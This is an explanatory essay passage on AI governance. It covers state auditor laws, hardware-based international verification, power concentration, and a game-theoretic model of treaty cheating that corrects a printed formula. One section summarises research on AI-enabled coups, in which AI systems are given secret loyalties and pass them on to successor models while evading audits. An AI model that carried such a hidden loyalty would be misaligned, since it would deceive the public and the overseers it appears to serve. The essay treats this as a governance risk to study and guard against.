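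Each year from 2029, the agency must report anonymized information on incidents and recommend any changes to the law. This is close to the annual review that Sastry and colleagues want. The law protects developers' safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation by their employer. It does not give equivalent protection to an auditor's employee who finds that the auditor is misusing a developer's secrets.

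In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. One, SB 813, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The other, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to a copy of AB 1405 published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026). The law also lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and bars auditors from silencing or punishing employees who do so.

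California's rules on independence are also more detailed. Auditors cannot assess their own work, and their staff cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Auditors also cannot assign anyone to the audit who had an important role at the company in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in access. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the state must explain why and give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. This process makes it harder for a government to remove an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

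The enacted text of California's AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, contains no confidentiality clause in the copy reproduced by CalMatters. It also drops a 12-month ban on auditors joining a company after auditing it. The March 2026 text banned unauthorised disclosure, according to AGORA's database entry *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version lists exceptions, including a court-enforceable subpoena and an official inquiry by a state or federal regulator, so an auditor could have given a company's secrets to a regulator without a court order.

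Auditors must keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. Contracts, trade-secret law and accountants' professional rules may protect these files, and the state can add standards of professional conduct. Until it does, an auditor who is not an accountant could hold ten years of sensitive records without the registry law itself requiring confidentiality. Illinois developers can reduce this risk by keeping the documents on their own premises.

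### Who should do the checking

These state laws leave international verification without an obvious operator. Baker and colleagues describe how to check compliance but deliberately leave open which organisations should do it.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer with their neutral data centre for confidential tests. The inspected party would keep control of its own hardware and data, and several neutral centres in different countries could repeat an important or disputed test, making a biased operator easier to expose. They also expect that a developer could use the same equipment to prove compliance with international, regional and domestic rules. This would save money but make it easier to add censorship rules, so the treaty would need to state which rules the equipment may check.

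*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that an international organisation inspect governments, which would regulate the companies themselves. The organisation would certify whether each state's regulation of AI met agreed standards. States would enforce the standards through trade, for instance by refusing to sell AI chips to countries without a certificate. The organisation would need to see far less company data than one that inspected companies directly. But it would depend on national regulators to report honestly, so the proposal suits states that already trust one another's institutions better than it suits rivals.

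Rivals could run an inspectorate together. Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both countries. Neither government can easily use the agency against the other, because both run it and both are subject to it. A drawback for the United States and China is that every inspector in such an agency would come from a rival's government or industry. Argentina and Brazil were also already reconciling when they founded theirs, and neither had nuclear weapons to give up.

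## Whether verification concentrates or spreads power

A joint inspectorate like the one Argentina and Brazil created makes it hard for either government to use the inspectors against the other, but the two together could still gain power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that control over computing is fairly widely distributed, although a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and large data centres. Those companies did not seem to be using their position for political ends. A central authority over large amounts of computing would change how control is distributed, and Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised power has in the past entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and led to poor economic decisions.

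### How the rule-makers could favour themselves

Governments that write the rules can exempt themselves. A treaty would probably treat military data centres differently from commercial ones, because states have good reason to keep military secrets from inspectors. A government could then move its most ambitious AI work to an exempt site while holding companies to limits it ignored. Governments could also avoid the limits by using older AI chips that lack flexHEG devices. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to register these chips and prevent secret stockpiles of them. Somebody would still have to decide who could use the chips, and governments would be tempted to choose their own laboratories.

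Large companies could benefit too. Sastry and colleagues warn that corporations might try to capture the regulator, getting it to serve their interests instead of the public's. An established company might support strict rules because the fixed costs of compliance keep smaller competitors out. If secure hardware, audits and legal advice cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. An established company could also lend the regulator its staff and testing methods, and a regulator short of experts might adopt tests that suited that company's models. Exempting small developers helps, but a start-up would face the full cost just as it grew large enough to compete.

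In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. He favors openness, broad consultation, and a balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself. His objection applies most clearly where a regulator decides who may build a model or collects information about its users. It applies less to a check that reveals only whether a training run stayed below an agreed size. Openness also has dangers. Sastry and colleagues note that a moderately skilled person who downloads a model's published weights does not need the computing power that went into training it.

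In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the US think tank R Street, Thierer (2023) instead favors continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. In the key points published with the study, R Street calls a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. It accepts that treaties can help with some malicious uses, but predicts that no major power will agree to hold back its own AI while its adversaries advance. If that prediction is right, major powers would stay out of a global scheme or exempt themselves, and the rules would mainly bind weaker countries.

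Countries without chip industries would have the least influence. Aarne and Petrie say that a verification agreement should ideally include every state able to produce AI chips. Those states could settle the rules among themselves and sell everyone else chips that already contained the verification devices. They could also leave the agreement more easily, because they could gradually switch to making unrestricted chips, while an importer could only stop buying.

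No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie consider keeping it that way so that no state or bloc could withdraw on its own. This would put the major powers on a more equal footing, but importers would have no independent supplier. A shared signature would give smaller states a say in the rules, but they would still have no way to withdraw.

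### A lawful monopoly on frontier AI

Verification could concentrate power most severely by protecting a single AI project from competition. Aarne and Petrie list several ways for rivals to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power between them, including moving all frontier development into a shared international project and using flexHEG devices to verify that nobody does similar work elsewhere. A national government could create its own monopoly by banning private frontier models and exempting a government laboratory. Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised development could slow economic growth unless many people could build on the resulting systems.

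*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use control of advanced AI to seize a country. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while working for that person. The system could then pass the loyalty on to later systems it helped design.

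A monopoly adds to these dangers because a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations a second available by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion digital workers. This estimate is very uncertain, but even at the low end, one person could command a million tireless digital experts.

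Davidson and colleagues judge the risk of a coup to be significantly higher with only one frontier project, though still serious with several. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers, and to build protections against a coup into any project they do centralise. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. Their argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

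An agreement does not have to create a monopoly. A rule that every large developer must test its models leaves the number of developers unchanged, apart from any that cannot afford to comply. Creating a monopoly would also require banning other projects and exempting the chosen one from the ban. If states created a joint project, officials from rival countries would watch one another, making it harder for any one leader to take over the project. That protection would disappear if a few officials controlled access to the computers.

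### One state escapes while the others stay bound

If flexHEG devices had a serious flaw, the approvers' power to veto rule changes could help one state to dominate the rest. Aarne and Petrie describe a worst case, which might unfold as follows:

1. Rival states put flexHEG devices on nearly all their AI chips. The shared ruleset limits the size of training runs, and every approver must sign any change.
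2. One state discovers a flaw that lets it remove the limit from a very large number of chips at once. It keeps the flaw secret and starts a forbidden training run.
3. The other states find out. They want either to repair the flaw or to lift the limit so that they can catch up.
4. The cheating state refuses to sign. Its own chips ignore the rules, while everyone else's go on obeying them.

The cheating state could also let the current rules expire and disable its rivals' chips, unless a majority could extend the rules. Even if it did, the other states would still be bound by the limit.

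The other states could try to break their own devices, but without knowing the flaw they might have to do so by hand. Suppose a state has 100,000 locked chips and 100 technicians who each need two hours to unlock one. Working eight hours a day, they would unlock 400 chips a day and need 250 days to unlock them all, while the cheating state might have unlocked all of its chips overnight. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic, destabilising action to stop the cheating state from becoming dominant. They add that the mere possibility of this disadvantage could make many key states reject a ruleset agreement.

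Designers could reduce this danger, though doing so has drawbacks. Pairing security processors from two blocs would help, because a flaw in one would not necessarily compromise the other. An agreement could let fewer approvers lift a restriction after proof of cheating, but states that wanted to escape the rules would then have a reason to make false accusations. Each side could also store a reserve of unrestricted chips under the other's observation. This would help the honest side respond to a violation, but a cheater could use its own reserve to get a head start.

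### How mutual checks could limit power

Verification could also make it harder for a small group to gain secret control of AI. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. If rival states checked each other's large clusters, a president or chief executive would struggle to hide a huge private project. Foreign verifiers would not depend on that person for their jobs, and their governments would want to know about any project that might threaten them.

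These checks would find only what the agreement required verifiers to look for. An AI system with a secret loyalty could pass every test for knowledge of biological weapons and stay within every limit on training size. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend separate audits that examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. They expect secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the developer has better technology than its overseers.

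Foreign verifiers might also have no interest in protecting another country's democracy. If they discovered preparations for a coup, their government could stay silent or use the information to bargain with the plotters. An agreement could make this harder by requiring verifiers to send their findings to the inspected country's legislature as well as its leader.

Control of military AI would matter most in a coup. Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls a largely AI-based military will in effect control the country. They suggest that hardware guarantees could help keep such forces under a proper chain of command, including democratic civilian control. For example, a device in each drone might sign a list of the cryptographic keys that can authorize orders to the drone. A court or legislature could then check that no general had added a key of their own.

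This idea is speculative. Aarne and Petrie do not know whether engineers could turn military commitments into rules that a machine can check, or stop an army from replacing the device with an unrestricted chip during a war. Proving who commands an army also does not establish whether that person should command it. A device could truthfully confirm that every drone obeyed the president alone. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They note that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so the limit would have to be low.

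Agreements could spread access to AI as well as knowledge about it. Aarne and Petrie describe one arrangement in which a leading state would place a copy of its model on other states' flexHEG devices, which would prevent anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. Unlike a country that rents a model over the internet, the recipients would have assurance that they could use the model in private and that the leading state could not take it back.

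Caps on computing would do less to equalise power. A cap on data-centre computing at current levels would preserve the advantage of the countries that already have the most computing. Limits on the size of training runs could still let the gap grow, because a country with more chips could use them to run AI systems that discover better algorithms.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise that their AI will not threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining nuclear deterrents. States that are behind have reason to demand limits or shared access early, because they will have less to bargain with once they have fallen far behind.

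### Would governments impose oversight anyway?

Aarne and Petrie defend flexHEGs partly by comparing them with the likely alternative. They think major governments will adopt such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology in power and danger. Governments that believe this will probably impose some oversight even without flexHEGs, and flexHEGs could make that oversight more private, transparent and multilateral. Aarne and Petrie's main example is the United States, which already controls and monitors exports of AI chips.

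Nuclear history partly supports this argument. In 1946 the US Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on the material for nuclear weapons. It also restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain, which had helped to develop the bomb. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, so the US imposed these strict national controls long before an international body could verify anything.

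The evidence from AI is more mixed. American states' safety laws, the pending Chip Security Act and Nvidia's compulsory monitoring software show that oversight is increasing. But none of them requires chips that a government can switch off remotely, so they do not show that governments without flexHEGs would gain the same power by other means. The argument is therefore more convincing for devices that only verify, which could replace intrusive inspections, than for devices that enforce rules.

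Governments might adopt verification systems even if AI alarms them less than nuclear weapons do. The United States is considering location checks on AI chips mainly to catch smugglers, and a government could install more powerful verification devices for similarly limited reasons. The hardware would then already be in place if officials later wanted to misuse it.

The comparison also assumes that the devices would replace harsher controls. A government could install them and still keep its export bans and reporting duties. Cheap, private checks might even increase total oversight, because officials could demand proof where an inspection would have been too expensive or unpopular. An agreement could guard against this by requiring states to repeal specified controls when the devices came into use. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would have officials recommend looser export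 rules but would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

### When cheating would pay

Even a fair agreement fails if states expect to gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie examine this problem with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it to get ahead in AI. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race is worth 0. The other quantities are:

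- *U(W)*, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A value of 1.5 means that victory is worth one and a half times as much as the agreement.
- *P(doom)*, the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides, such as a destructive war or loss of control over AI.
- *P(W|D)*, the probability that the side that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe.

Multiplying the three gives the expected value of cheating. Cooperation is stable as long as this is less than the value of keeping the agreement:

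*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, victory is worth 1.5 (*U(W)*) and *P(doom)* is 0.1. Since 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.35, the first cheat's chance of winning must stay below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If victory is worth 2, the limit falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Fast detection helps because it gives the cheat less time to build a lead. If detection were immediate, the chance of winning would stay close to 0.5.

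If a catastrophe is likely enough, cheating does not pay even for a side that is certain to win. Setting *P(W|D)* to 1 reduces the condition to *U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) < 1, which rearranges to

*P(doom)* > 1 − 1/*U(W)*

Aarne and Petrie instead print *P(doom)* > 1/*U(W)*, which does not follow from their own condition. They may have confused the probability of a catastrophe with the probability of avoiding one, which does have to be below 1/*U(W)*. The two formulas agree only when victory is worth 2:

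| Value of victory, *U(W)* | Derived threshold, 1 − 1/*U(W)* | Printed threshold, 1/*U(W)* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The mistake matters most when victory is very valuable. If *U(W)* is 3 and *P(doom)* is 0.4, the printed formula wrongly implies that cooperation always holds. A side certain of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from cheating, compared with 1 from cooperating. The mistake does not affect the limits of 0.74 and 0.56, because they come from the original condition.

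The result depends heavily on how much states value victory. Even if cheating is detected immediately, the cheating state still has about a 0.5 chance of winning, so no verification system can make the agreement stable at a *P(doom)* of 0.1 once *U(W)* exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie estimate that *U(W)* would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 as a compromise with the view that states care little about gains beyond what they already have. The model treats each state as a single player, but a leader who hoped to rule through an AI-enabled coup might value victory much more than the country would.

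The risk of catastrophe has less influence on the decision to cheat when it is small. Aarne and Petrie use a risk of 10 per cent, based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because a race without coordination would presumably be more dangerous, and because they also count lesser catastrophes. The model uses the risk that a government perceives. With *U(W)* at 1.5, a government that saw no risk would cheat if its chance of winning exceeded 0.67, not far below the threshold of 0.74 at a 10 per cent risk.

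Treating defeat as equal to a catastrophe may make cooperation look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.5, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.61. Abuse of the verification system could also lower the limit. If spying or coercion made the agreement worth 0.9 instead of 1, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.67.

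A state that is already ahead might refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning and the values in the main example, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would expect from cooperating. It would join only if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08 or if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that a state far ahead could give up part of its lead to make its AI safer. No level of danger would therefore guarantee cooperation in practice, whichever formula is used.

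### Verification alone or enforcement by the chips

Aarne and Petrie conclude that, if verification were enough to address the dangers, an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable than one that used chips to enforce a ruleset. A state that caught its rival cheating could stop complying at once, which would limit the rival's advantage. If its chips enforced the ruleset, the state would first have to remove those restrictions, giving the rival more time to build a lead.

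Verification alone gives governments less power than rules enforced by the chips themselves, which would let the states that approve the rules decide what everyone else's chips could compute. With verification alone, officials who wanted to stop a developer would still need a law, sanctions or force, all of which are easier to see and challenge than a chip silently blocking a computation.

Enforcement could better protect privacy if chips blocked forbidden work by themselves, because governments would have less need to record who owned them or collect proof of how people used them. Aarne and Petrie think that a mature system might leave most AI computing largely untracked. They still expect some inspections, because owners could tamper with the devices and because a chip cannot detect every harmful use. A government that relied on enforcement might therefore be able to stop more of its citizens'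 computing while knowing less about it.

An agreement that only verifies compliance could collapse suddenly, because both sides would still own many unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for dangerous, prohibited work. In the model, this raises *P(doom)* and so discourages cheating, but it would also make any collapse more harmful. Enforced rules would slow such a rush because most chips would remain restricted, but one state might escape the rules while the others stayed bound by them.

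Enforcement would be the safer choice if a brief violation, perhaps even a few hours of forbidden work, could give one state a permanent advantage before its rivals could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not consider this plausible in 2025, provided that verification worked almost in real time. If it became plausible, states would have a much stronger reason to accept locks in their chips.

States could also combine the approaches by having chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and developers share verified test results for other powerful models. Aarne and Petrie find this promising, partly because it may be impossible to write a program that recognises every dangerous computation. The combination would restrict fewer users than a comprehensive ruleset, and a state that escaped the restrictions would gain less of an advantage. However, the chips would still be able to block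 training, and the approvers could later agree to use that ability much more widely.
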